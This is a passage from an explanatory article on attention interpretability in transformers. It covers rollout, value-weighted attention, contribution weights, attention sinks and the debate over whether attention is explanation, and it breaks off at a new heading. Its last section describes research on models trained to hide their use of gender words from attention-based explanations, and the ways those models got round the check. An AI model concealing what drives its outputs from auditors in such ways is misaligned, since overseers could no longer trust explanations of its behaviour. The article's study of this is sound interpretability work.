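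Rollout assumes that information mixes in proportion to the average attention weights, that the residual stream always carries half of it, and that the MLP layers don't change the mixture. It is useful for finding which input tokens could have passed information to the final position through intermediate tokens. But because it averages over heads first, it can hide the few heads that matter.

Rollout has a further problem in models that generate text from left to right. The first token can attend only to itself, so it keeps any weight that reaches it, while every other token passes some of its weight to earlier tokens. With three tokens, 32 layers and attention spread evenly over the visible tokens, rollout gives the first token 99.98% of the total. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that in a model with attention alone, the combined weight converges exponentially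 towards the first token as layers are added. Abnar and Zuidema, whose small model also let tokens attend to later ones, warned of this bias and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can see. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) developed a corpus-level version of rollout that matched gradients and the effects of blanking out tokens much better than rollout with a fixed residual share.

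### How far the rules agree

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared three of these rules on the same text. They used 3,270 true-or-false questions from BoolQ, a dataset that pairs each question with a passage, and split the prompts into 27,516 sentence-level segments. They extracted attention weights from four Qwen 2.5 models and one Llama model. For each token, they calculated the mean and maximum over all heads and layers, as well as the rollout, always from the position where the answer begins. They then added up the token scores within each segment.

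They measured agreement with r², the square of the correlation, or the fraction of the variation in one score that a straight-line function of another explains. r² ranged from about 0.67 to 0.96 between the mean and the maximum, but was at most 0.054 between rollout and either of them. Switching from the mean to the maximum might therefore give a similar result on these prompts, but switching to rollout would mean measuring something almost unrelated.

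Some of the agreement between the mean and the maximum may come from adding up scores within segments, since longer segments tend to score higher under both rules. This agreement does not show that the two rules would agree about a two-token name. The bias towards the first token may explain much of the disagreement with rollout, because Chlenski and colleagues applied the original formula to left-to-right models.

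Each rule gave similar results across models, with a median r² between models of 0.90 for the mean and 0.86 for both the maximum and rollout. Rules that barely agree with each other can all be consistent across models, so this consistency doesn't show which rule is right.

Chlenski and colleagues also deleted each segment in turn and measured how far this moved a model towards "true" or "false". Attention in one open model explained almost none of the variation in these effects in another. The median r² was 0.005 or less for all three rules, and the highest value for any pair was 0.063. However, deleting a segment can move the answer in either direction, while an attention score is never negative, so even a perfect measure of how much each segment mattered could correlate weakly with these effects. Comparing attention with the size of the effects, regardless of direction, would be a fairer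 test of whether attention measures importance.

Some of the rules agree so little with each other that a researcher who tries several and reports the one that best separates right answers from wrong ones will probably overstate the link between attention and correctness. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the rule on one set of questions and testing it on another.

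## Why a token's attention weight differs from its contribution

A head adds up value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, so the result depends on the vectors as well as the weights. Suppose a head gives a comma a weight of 0.9 and "Jordan" a weight of 0.1. After the output matrix, the comma's value vector is (0.1, 0) and that of "Jordan" is (0, 3). The head's output is

0.9 × (0.1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 3) = (0.09, 0.3)

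The comma has nine times the weight of "Jordan", but the output points almost entirely in the direction of "Jordan". Along the output's direction, the comma supplies about 8% of the output and "Jordan" about 92%. Under every rule for combining attention weights, this head would appear to attend mainly to a surface token.

### Value-weighted attention

The simplest correction is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed this measure a year after researchers began to dispute whether attention weights explain a model's output. It now usually goes by the name of value-weighted attention:

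value-weighted attention = α × ‖v‖

Here α is the attention weight, v is the value vector multiplied by the output matrix, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. In the example, the comma scores 0.09 and "Jordan" scores 0.3.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured value-weighted attention in BERT, an older Google model in which each token can attend to the whole text, using 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT gives large attention weights to punctuation and to the separator token that marks the end of a paragraph. These tokens add little by this measure, because their vectors tend to be short where their weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary words.

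They also found that common words have shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its attention weight. Function words are among the most common words in English, so raw weights probably exaggerate their contribution compared with that of names and dates, at least in BERT.

Kobayashi and colleagues compared attention weights with value-weighted attention in a German-to-English translation model. With each measure, they matched every English word to the German word with the highest score, then checked the matches against word pairs marked by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with value-weighted attention. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so the choice of layer mattered far more than the choice of measure.

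### Contribution weights

Value-weighted attention ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions both score highly, even if they cancel and leave almost nothing in the output. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* instead used the distance between a token's vector and the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, object that a distance can't distinguish a token that reinforces the output from one that opposes it. They project each token's weighted vector onto the output o:

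c = ⟨o, αv⟩ / ‖o‖² = α × (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, v)

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. The right-hand side writes the contribution weight c as the product of the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to that of the output vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In the example, the product is 0.9 × 0.32 × 0.29, or about 0.08, for the comma and 0.1 × 9.58 × 0.96, or about 0.92, for "Jordan".

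Contribution weights always sum to 1, because the weighted vectors sum to o and the projection of o onto itself is the whole of it. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative. They can also be greater than 1, as a second invented head shows:

| Token | Weight | Value vector | Weighted vector | Value-weighted attention | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
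| B | 0.3 | (−3, 0) | (−0.9, 0) | 0.9 | −1.8 |
| C | 0.2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | | (0.1, 0.2) | | 1.0 |

A and B almost cancel, together supplying only 0.2 of the output. C supplies the other 0.8, although it has the lowest weight and the lowest value-weighted attention. A's figure of 2.0 is not an ordinary share, because B cancels most of it. When large vectors cancel, adding up the contributions of a group of tokens is safer than interpreting any one of them.

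The output o can come from a single head or from the layer's whole attention block. For the whole block, the contribution weights sum to 1 across all heads and tokens, so a head that adds little to the layer's output gets a small total, even though its attention weights sum to 1 like every other head's.

### Testing the measures by removing tokens

If a measure identifies important tokens, removing those tokens should damage the model's predictions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested four measures on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They used maths word problems from GSM8K and educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, cut to at most 512 tokens.

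In each head, the researchers scored every token by its average importance to its own position and all later ones. They then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero, one layer after another, so that each change carried forward into the next layer. In separate runs, they removed the lowest-scoring tokens. They recorded the change in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. If the importance measure is good, perplexity rises a lot when the highest-scoring tokens are removed and only a little when the lowest-scoring ones are.

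Raw attention weights performed worst. Value-weighted attention did better, and dividing it by the length of the layer's output improved it slightly further. The absolute value of the contribution weight performed best, and adding direction brought the largest improvement of any step. The small effect of dividing by the output's length is unsurprising because the divisor is the same for every token at a given position, so it can change the ranking only when scores are averaged over positions.

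Contribution weights performed better in all conditions when tokens were selected for removal separately within each layer. When tokens were ranked across all layers at once, the advantage narrowed, and contribution weights performed better in most conditions.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also removed low-scoring tokens while Llama-3.1-8B answered exam questions from MMLU, pronoun puzzles from Winogrande, and true-or-false questions from BoolQ. With contribution weights, they could remove more tokens before accuracy fell than with any other measure they tested. This is evidence that contribution weights can be used to identify tokens the model can do without. They did not test whether contributions from constraint tokens are larger on the questions a model gets right.

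The main test excluded attention sinks from removal, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone identified as tokens whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the text's first token. When they allowed sinks to be removed, taking out the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. Under the test's rule, that damage would count in favour of attention weights, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone count it against them because sinks carry no meaning and the aim was to find tokens that do. The ranking therefore holds for tokens with content, such as names and dates. It doesn't show that contribution weights find everything a model depends on, because several of Qwen3-8B's sinks scored low on most of the measures, yet removing them hurt the model early.

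How far off are raw weights for ordinary tokens? Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor explains in Llama-3.1-8B. These are their r² values on FineWeb-Edu, where 1 would mean a perfect prediction:

| Factors used | First token | All later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Attention weight × relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
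| Attention weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For tokens after the first, the attention weight is a rough guide to contribution, explaining a little under half of the variation. Knowing the value vector's direction improves the estimate more than knowing its length. For the first token, the attention weight is almost useless.

### How attention sinks distort attention shares

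Researchers came across attention sinks while trying to reduce the memory that models need to generate long texts. A model has to store the keys and values of every earlier token, and an obvious way to use less memory is to keep only the most recent ones. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the model kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens of the text and the latest 1,020.

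The opening words of a book can't matter much to a sentence tens of thousands of tokens later. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity rose only to 5.60, so the model depended on having tokens in those positions, but their content was almost irrelevant.

One explanation for high attention weights on the first tokens is that a head's weights must sum to 1, so the head has to put any spare attention on some token. The first tokens are convenient because every later position can attend to them.

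Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of its attention on average. On sequences of 64 tokens, 99% of heads in the base version of Llama-3-8B had a sink, as did 97% in Mistral-7B and 77% in GPT2-XL. In Llama-3-8B, 91% still had one when the input was random tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector contains nothing about the rest of the prompt. If the text always begins with the same special token, attending to that token gives a head no information about the question.

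Sinks take up so much attention that they can reverse a comparison between two questions. Suppose one head has these invented weights:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Constraint tokens | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Other tokens | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Constraint share without the sink | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The constraint tokens' share of attention is twice as high on question 2 as on question 1. If we leave out the sink and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, their share is higher on question 1.

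Leaving out the sink isn't always the better choice. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that if the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is

output ≈ (1 − sink weight) × (average of the other value vectors, using the rescaled weights)

The more weight a head puts on the sink, the weaker its output. The head selects the constraint tokens more sharply on question 1 than on question 2, but it runs at only a fifth of its full strength on question 1, compared with three fifths on question 2. If the value vectors are the same in both cases, it writes twice as much of the constraint tokens' content into the residual stream on question 2. The raw share combines selectivity and strength, while the rescaled share measures only selectivity and may make a nearly inactive head look important. Reporting both figures lets readers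 see whether selectivity or strength changed.

In *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues count a token as a sink only if it receives high attention and contributes little to the output. A name that receives 0.8 of a head's attention and supplies most of the head's output is therefore not a sink, and excluding it because of its high weight would remove the signal a researcher is looking for.

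### Passive store or active suppression

On the passive account, a sink is a token that absorbs a head's surplus attention. Its value vector is short, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output. Gu and colleagues found such short vectors at the first token of Llama-3-8B. They also trained models with a form of attention whose weights don't have to sum to 1, and no sinks appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful because attending to them keeps heads from mixing too much information between tokens.

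Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks also suppress other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the values of ordinary tokens tend to point in a shared direction, with an average cosine of about 0.2 between them. The first token's value points slightly the other way, with a cosine of about −0.2. Many small weights on irrelevant tokens could therefore add up to a drift in the shared direction, which the sink would partly cancel.

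Shrinking the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 steadily raised perplexity. If the sink were only a store for spare attention, perplexity should have changed little.

They also point to the length of a head's output, which is shortest when the sink takes somewhat less than all the attention. Suppose the other tokens' average vector has length 1 and the sink's has length 0.3, with a cosine of −0.2 between them. The output is then shortest, at 0.27, when the sink weight is 0.88, compared with 0.30 when the sink weight is 1. However, this pattern is weak evidence that the sink's vector opposes the others, because the minimum would still come before 1, at a sink weight of 0.92, if the vectors were at right angles. The negative cosine and the effect on perplexity are better evidence.

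Fu and colleagues favour the passive account. In Qwen3-8B, setting the value of the first token (the sink) to zero only in heads where it received more than 0.75 of the attention left the average score on nine benchmarks almost unchanged (70.36 before, 70.38 after). Setting it to zero in every head cut the average to 64.10 and the MMLU score from 75.42 to 50.27, although GSM8K barely changed. They call this second loss negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a 25-point fall on MMLU. The larger Qwen3-14B lost much less, with MMLU falling from 79.05 to 74.67.

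These results conflict less than the two accounts suggest. The sink's value seems not to matter when a head sends nearly all its attention to the sink, but it can matter a good deal when the sink takes a moderate share. Cunningham and Muça Cirone changed the value in all heads of the layers they chose, so their result may come mostly from heads that give the sink a moderate share of attention.

Neither experiment establishes that the damage comes from lost suppression. Su and colleagues describe another explanation, in which a sink adds nearly the same vector at every position and for every input. Later layers may depend on that constant vector, so removing it would cause damage whatever its direction. Replacing the sink's value vector with one of equal length, at right angles to the other tokens' value vectors, would help distinguish the two explanations.

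The first token, which acts as an attention sink, makes a small but positive contribution on average. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it receives 0.708 of the attention and has a contribution weight of 0.142. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it receives 0.632 and has a contribution weight of 0.243. A positive contribution is compatible with suppression, because the contribution weight measures agreement with the layer's final output, while suppression concerns the direction of the other tokens' values.

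Sinks may also have different functions in different heads. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in transformers that process images. The two look alike on a map of attention weights but differ in their values. One kind had values near zero, and setting them to exactly zero changed little. The other had values of normal size and passed the same information to many positions, and removing its contribution changed the model's representations.

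*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models that take both images and text. In models with full attention, sinks within the image took 29% to 77% of the attention paid to the image, but the vector they contributed was only 3% to 16% as long as the full output vector. In the layers of Gemma-4 that can attend only to nearby tokens, sinks had value vectors of ordinary size and supplied most of the output, so discarding every heavily attended token without content would remove most of what those layers add. Work that uses sinks to detect errors needs the same caution, because *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that only some sinks noticeably influence the output.

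Some newer models have less need for a sink token. GPT-OSS has its extra learned score. DeepSeek-V4 has a similar one, though Fu and colleagues note that its first token can still receive substantial attention. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current position. According to *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), sinks disappear in models with output gates. But the gate is another factor that attention weights don't include, so a head could give a player's name a weight of 0.9 and still add almost nothing if its gate is at 0.01.

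### Weighting heads by their causal effect

Contribution weights describe what a token adds to an attention output, but not whether that output affects the answer. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, combine value-weighted attention with a measured effect. For each head h and token t, they calculate

λ(h) × α(h, t) × ‖V(h, t)‖

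and average the result over many prompts. V is the head's value vector before the output matrix, and λ is the head's causal effect, which they measure by activation patching.

Chowdhury and colleagues prompted the model with lists of 29 numbers in which the steps between neighbouring numbers eventually repeat. One list contains 411, 417, 409 early on and ends with 444, 450. The last step is +6, and the earlier +6 step, from 411 to 417, was followed by a step of −8, so the next number should be 442. To find λ for a head, they ran the model on a list that contained only the number 100, but replaced the head's output at the final position with its output from the run on the patterned list. In this example, λ is the resulting rise in the probability of 92 (100 − 8).

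Across 100 lists that the model continued correctly, the five highest-scoring tokens were all needed for the task. In the example, four of them are 450 and 444, which give the last step; 417, which completes the earlier matching step; and 409, where the model stores the step of −8. The fifth marks where the pattern starts to repeat. A separate patching experiment also found a strong effect at the position of 409, so the score for that token agrees with a direct intervention.

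The causal factor improves on plain averages over heads because a head that doesn't affect the answer gets a score near zero, however strongly it attends to a token. But patching measures one effect for the whole head, and the score divides that effect among the tokens using only their attention weights and vector lengths. In the table with tokens A, B and C, it would give most of the credit to A and B, even though their vectors almost cancel. The score also covers only what heads collect at the final position, so it gives no direct credit to a token whose information reached that position through another token.

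### What a contribution leaves out

Even a perfect measure of contribution would apply to the vector at each position, and in later layers those vectors hold information from several words, so a contribution credited to a comma may come from a name that the comma attended to in an earlier layer. To trace the information back to the name, one has to follow it through the earlier layers, including the MLP layers, which don't split neatly into a sum over tokens.

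A contribution weight also leaves out what happens after the attention output is computed. It gives a token's share of that one output, which may be tiny compared with the vector already in the residual stream. Later layers can respond strongly to some directions and ignore others. In the example at the start of this section, the comma supplied 8% of the output (0.09, 0.3). If later layers used only the first number, the comma would have supplied all of the output that affected the answer, and "Jordan" none of it.

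## What it means for attention to explain an output

Researchers can agree on how much attention a name received and still disagree about whether that attention explains the answer, because they use "explain" for four different claims.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Attention predicts whether the output is correct | Compare attention on right and wrong answers |
| Attention is plausible: it looks convincing to a person | Ask people |
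| Attention is faithful: it correctly identifies what the model used | Compare it with evidence about the model's computation, such as the effect of removing tokens |
| Changing the attention changes the output | Change the weights and run the model again |

Each claim can be true while the next one is false. For example, a head might give the last full stop of the prompt 0.7 of its attention when the model is going to be right and 0.4 when it is going to be wrong. The weight would be a good error detector, but the full stop would not explain why the model gave a particular answer, such as "1963".

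*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical explanation that is plausible but not faithful. A system displays a heat map that shades each token by its supposed importance. It shades random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. These maps would help people decide when to trust the model, because the sensible-looking ones accompany right answers, but the maps would not show which tokens the model used.

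Attention weights can correctly show which tokens a model used even when blocking that attention doesn't change the output. For example, if a prompt mentions Michael Jordan twice, one head may retrieve the name from the first mention. Blocking that attention may lead another head to retrieve it from the second, leaving the answer unchanged.

Finally, attention can be necessary for an answer without predicting whether the answer is right. A head might give the name the same weight on every question, while the errors come from an MLP layer that retrieves the wrong year. Blocking the head would then make the right answers wrong. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a certain word. Where the model was most inclined to use the word, average attention to its mention in the instruction was nearly the same when the model used it (0.011) as when it complied (0.012). That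 average doesn't predict compliance, but this doesn't show that the instruction had no effect.

### Why people can't judge faithfulness by looking

Jacovi and Goldberg objected that many researchers blurred the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, which predates their paper. They argued that human judgement can measure only plausibility, since anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need an explanation. They also argued against comparing explanations with human-provided correct labels, because those labels reflect what people think the model should have done, and a good method should explain wrong outputs as well as right ones.

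This matters for constraint tokens because they are defined by reference to the right answer. In the car wash question, most people would expect a good explanation to highlight "wash my car". But if the model answers "walk" because of "50 meters", a faithful explanation has to highlight that distance. Rejecting the explanation for missing the constraint would mistake a flaw in the model's reasoning for a flaw in the explanation.

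### Jain and Wallace's two requirements

The dispute over attention began in earnest with Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*. They were interested in faithfulness, and they argued that faithful attention weights should meet two requirements:

- **Agreement.** The weights should correlate with other measures of how much each word matters.
- **Alternatives.** Very different weights should produce a different prediction. If they don't, they are an equally plausible explanation of the same prediction.

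Most of their models were bidirectional LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network common before transformers replaced it. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time, updating a running state at each word. The bidirectional version also processes the text backwards, so the state at each word can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

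Jain and Wallace used ten datasets. Seven were for yes-or-no classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether a hospital discharge summary has the code for diabetes. Two were for answering questions about a text, and one was for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

To test agreement, they compared how attention ranks the words with the rankings from two other measures. The gradient estimates how sensitive the prediction is to each word, here with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn and records how much the prediction changes. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the fraction of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

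| Comparison | Lowest average τ | Highest average τ |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM attention and gradients | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| LSTM attention and leave-one-out | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Attention and gradients in a model that processes each word separately | 0.48 | 0.84 |

The averages vary with the dataset and the predicted class. On IMDB film reviews, the τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 in the LSTM and about 0.65 in the simpler model. Jain and Wallace suspected that the difference comes from the LSTM's states, which may each contain information from every word. Attention assigns weights to these states, but a heat map displays the weights as if they belonged to single words.

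The low figures could partly reflect noise, since the order of irrelevant words is more or less arbitrary. But this noise should also have reduced the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet their τ was on average more than 0.2 higher than the τ between attention and leave-one-out.

To test alternatives, Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times without changing anything else. The median change in the prediction was often small, even where one word had received most of the attention. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving a classifier's prediction by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that had almost no overlap with the originals.

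In one film review, the model's attention focused on "waste", and its score was 0.01, which is strongly negative. The score was still 0.01 under the alternative weights, which focused on "was". Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction.

The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the model classified a patient as diabetic, changing the attention did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words strongly indicate diabetes, so the model can't make that prediction without attending to them.

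### Removing what the model attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asking only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever words those vectors represent. Their models sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Serrano and Smith set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed.

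Serrano and Smith tested some models that attended to words within each sentence and then to whole sentences. In the recurrent version, they removed either the sentence with the most attention or a random one. On one dataset, removing the top sentence changed the label in about 9% of cases, compared with about 2% for a random sentence. So attention contained some information about a sentence's importance. But in 84% to 90% of cases across the four datasets, neither removal changed the label.

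Serrano and Smith point out that a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic. Removing one of them does not change the label, even if the model used that sentence. The low rate of changed labels is therefore weak evidence against faithfulness.

Their stronger test removed items one by one from the top of a ranking until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention often needed fewer than a random order, but usually more than a ranking by gradient. The gradient here measures how much the model's decision would shift if an item's attention weight rose slightly. They tested 16 models whose states mixed information from several words. In ten of these, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of the texts. In all 16, it beat attention at least 1.6 times as often as it lost.

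This gradient depends on the item's vector, which the attention weight leaves out. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight gives a quantity much like a contribution weight, except that it measures the item's effect on the decision. Ranking items by this product often required slightly fewer removals than ranking them by the gradient alone.

The gap between attention and gradients depended on how far information had spread between words before reaching the attention layer. Labels changed after far fewer removals when each state could draw only on a word's near neighbours, and after fewer still when the states did not mix words at all. In the models without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace independently found the same pattern with a different test. Both results suggest that attention identifies important words reasonably well when each vector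 represents one word, but poorly when each represents many.

One possible remedy is sparse attention, which sets many weights to exactly zero, leaving only a few inputs. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) tested this with LSTMs and transformers on three text classification tasks. Sparse attention did not reveal a core set of important inputs, and the correlation between attention and other importance measures fell. The paper suggests that sparsity may encourage a model to mix more information into each vector, which would explain why the remedy failed.

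### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, directed most of their reply at the alternatives requirement. They made four objections.

The first concerns the tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared LSTMs that learned their attention weights with LSTMs trained to give every word equal attention. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. Equal attention lowered F1 from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. If a model does just as well with equal weights, it is no surprise that shuffling its learned weights has little effect. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and they dropped the two news datasets and kept four others.

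They also measured how much attention varies by chance by training eight copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting values. On texts the model judged not to show diabetes, the copies already had quite different attention weights, so the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there are less impressive. On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, attention was stable across the copies.

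Their third objection is that Jain and Wallace did not produce a model that attends in the alternative way. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text and inserted them into an already trained model. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, while the classifier's output is a single number. Fixing that number and the sum of the weights still leaves 177 dimensions in which the weights can vary, so alternatives are usually easy to find.

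Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to be adversaries. Each adversary had to match the original model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible:

loss = (difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

A larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. The resulting difference is measured on a scale from 0, for identical weights, to 0.693, for weights with no overlap.

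| Dataset | Original F1 | F1 of an adversary with a difference above 0.4 | F1 when the difference is almost at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.643 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.872 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.885 |

The adversarial models' attention could differ considerably from the original model's without lowering F1. Pushing the difference almost to its maximum hurt F1 on the diabetes task but lowered it by less than 0.02 on IMDB. Training whole models therefore weakens Jain and Wallace's result on some tasks but largely preserves it on others.

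The last objection is that an output can have more than one explanation. If a review calls a film both "boring" and "a waste of time", attention to either phrase could explain a negative prediction. This objection is convincing when a text contains several sufficient reasons, but less so for "was", which is not a reason to dislike a film. However, the LSTM's state at "was" may contain information from the negative words around it. Both sets of weights could then correctly identify states that are enough for the prediction, but the weights on "was" would mislead anyone who took them to show which words mattered.

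### A different test of agreement

Wiegreffe and Pinter did not dispute Jain and Wallace's correlations, which they found convincing. They offered another way to test whether attention identifies important words. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately, gave it fixed attention weights from elsewhere, and measured its F1:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
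|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| An adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. It processes each word without its neighbours, so the LSTM's weights must contain information about which words matter for the task. The adversaries' weights were much less useful on three of the four datasets.

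This shows that the weights are informative, but not that they are faithful to how the LSTM works. A doctor's list of important words might also help the simple network, although it would contain nothing about the LSTM. The IMDB adversary supports Jain and Wallace's warning. Its F1 was 0.905, as good as the original's, so a user who saw only that score could not tell that its attention was a bad guide to the important words.

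Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that adversarial attention exists for LSTMs on some classification tasks, and say this should worry anyone who treats attention as the one true, faithful account of a model's reasoning. They also concede that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though less easy than Jain and Wallace's search suggested. Their defence of attention as explanation is strongest for people who want only a plausible explanation, since a second plausible explanation does not refute the first.

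Jacovi and Goldberg trace part of the disagreement to unstated assumptions. Jain and Wallace's test assumes that similar decisions on similar inputs involve similar reasoning. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models rely more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, though two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result. Removal tests such as Serrano and Smith's assume that each part of the input contributes independently. None of these assumptions holds in general.

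Jacovi and Goldberg also think that every method would fail a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, because any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs. On that view, attention in Jain and Wallace's LSTM was more faithful for patients the model classified as diabetic than for most film reviews.

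### Models trained to hide what they use

The hardest case for defenders of attention comes from Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They trained models to keep attention away from words that the models needed. For each task they listed forbidden words, added up the attention on them, and included a penalty in the training loss:

penalty = −λ log(1 − attention on the forbidden words)

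The penalty is zero when the forbidden words receive no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches 1. The loss does not penalize the model for using those words without attending to them.

Pruthi and colleagues trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies. They adjusted the data so that most surgeons were men and most other physicians were women, and forbade words that indicate gender. In a second task, models labeled biographies as male or female. The labels depended entirely on the pronouns, which were the forbidden words. For a third task, Pruthi and colleagues attached an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each film review and forbade the whole review. The models included LSTMs and a version of BERT with 12 layers of 12 heads. The BERT rows below give the attention to forbidden words in the head that attended to them most.

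| Model and task | Attention on forbidden words, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Accuracy without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, occupation | 50.3% → 0.08% | 96.4% → 96.4% | 93.3% |
| BERT, gender | 99.7% → under 0.001% | 100% → 99.9% | 72.8% |
| BERT, sentiment | 96.2% → under 0.01% | 90.8% → 90.7% | 50.4% |
| LSTM, sentiment | 77.7% → 0.04% | 76.9% → 60.6% | 49.1% |

The LSTM lost much of its accuracy on the sentiment task, but in the other three cases the attention almost disappeared with practically no loss of accuracy. The gender task is the clearest example, because a model without the pronouns reached only 72.8%, so a model that scores 99.9% must be using them, regardless of its attention weights.

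Two of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections don't apply to Pruthi and colleagues' experiments. Pruthi and colleagues trained whole models rather than inserting attention weights afterwards. On the gender task, the remaining attention can't count as a second valid explanation, because the words it falls on are not enough to reach the model's accuracy. The occupation task is less clear-cut, since a model can label 93.3% of the biographies correctly without any gender words.

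Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which the models got around the penalty. An LSTM can move information about a pronoun into the states of neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero in the trained LSTM, it still labelled over 99% of the biographies correctly. A simpler model that doesn't mix information between words dropped to about 50% in the same test. It had learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their tiny weights. Contribution weights could reveal the second method but not the first, because the LSTM had already moved the information away from the pronoun's position.

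Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions from the original occupation model, with words highlighted by attention, and thought that gender had influenced 66% of them. For the manipulated model, the figure was 0%. They also rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions on a scale from 1 to 4, giving the original model 3.00 on average and the manipulated one 2.67. Three participants are too few to give precise rates, but they found the manipulated model's explanations plausible even though those explanations were wrong about the role of gender.

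The experiment shows that low attention on a word does not prove that a model ignores it. But these models were built to deceive, using a penalty that ordinary training lacks, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary models rely on words that get little attention. The result matters most for audits, where a developer may have a reason to hide what a model uses.

### The case for input attribution

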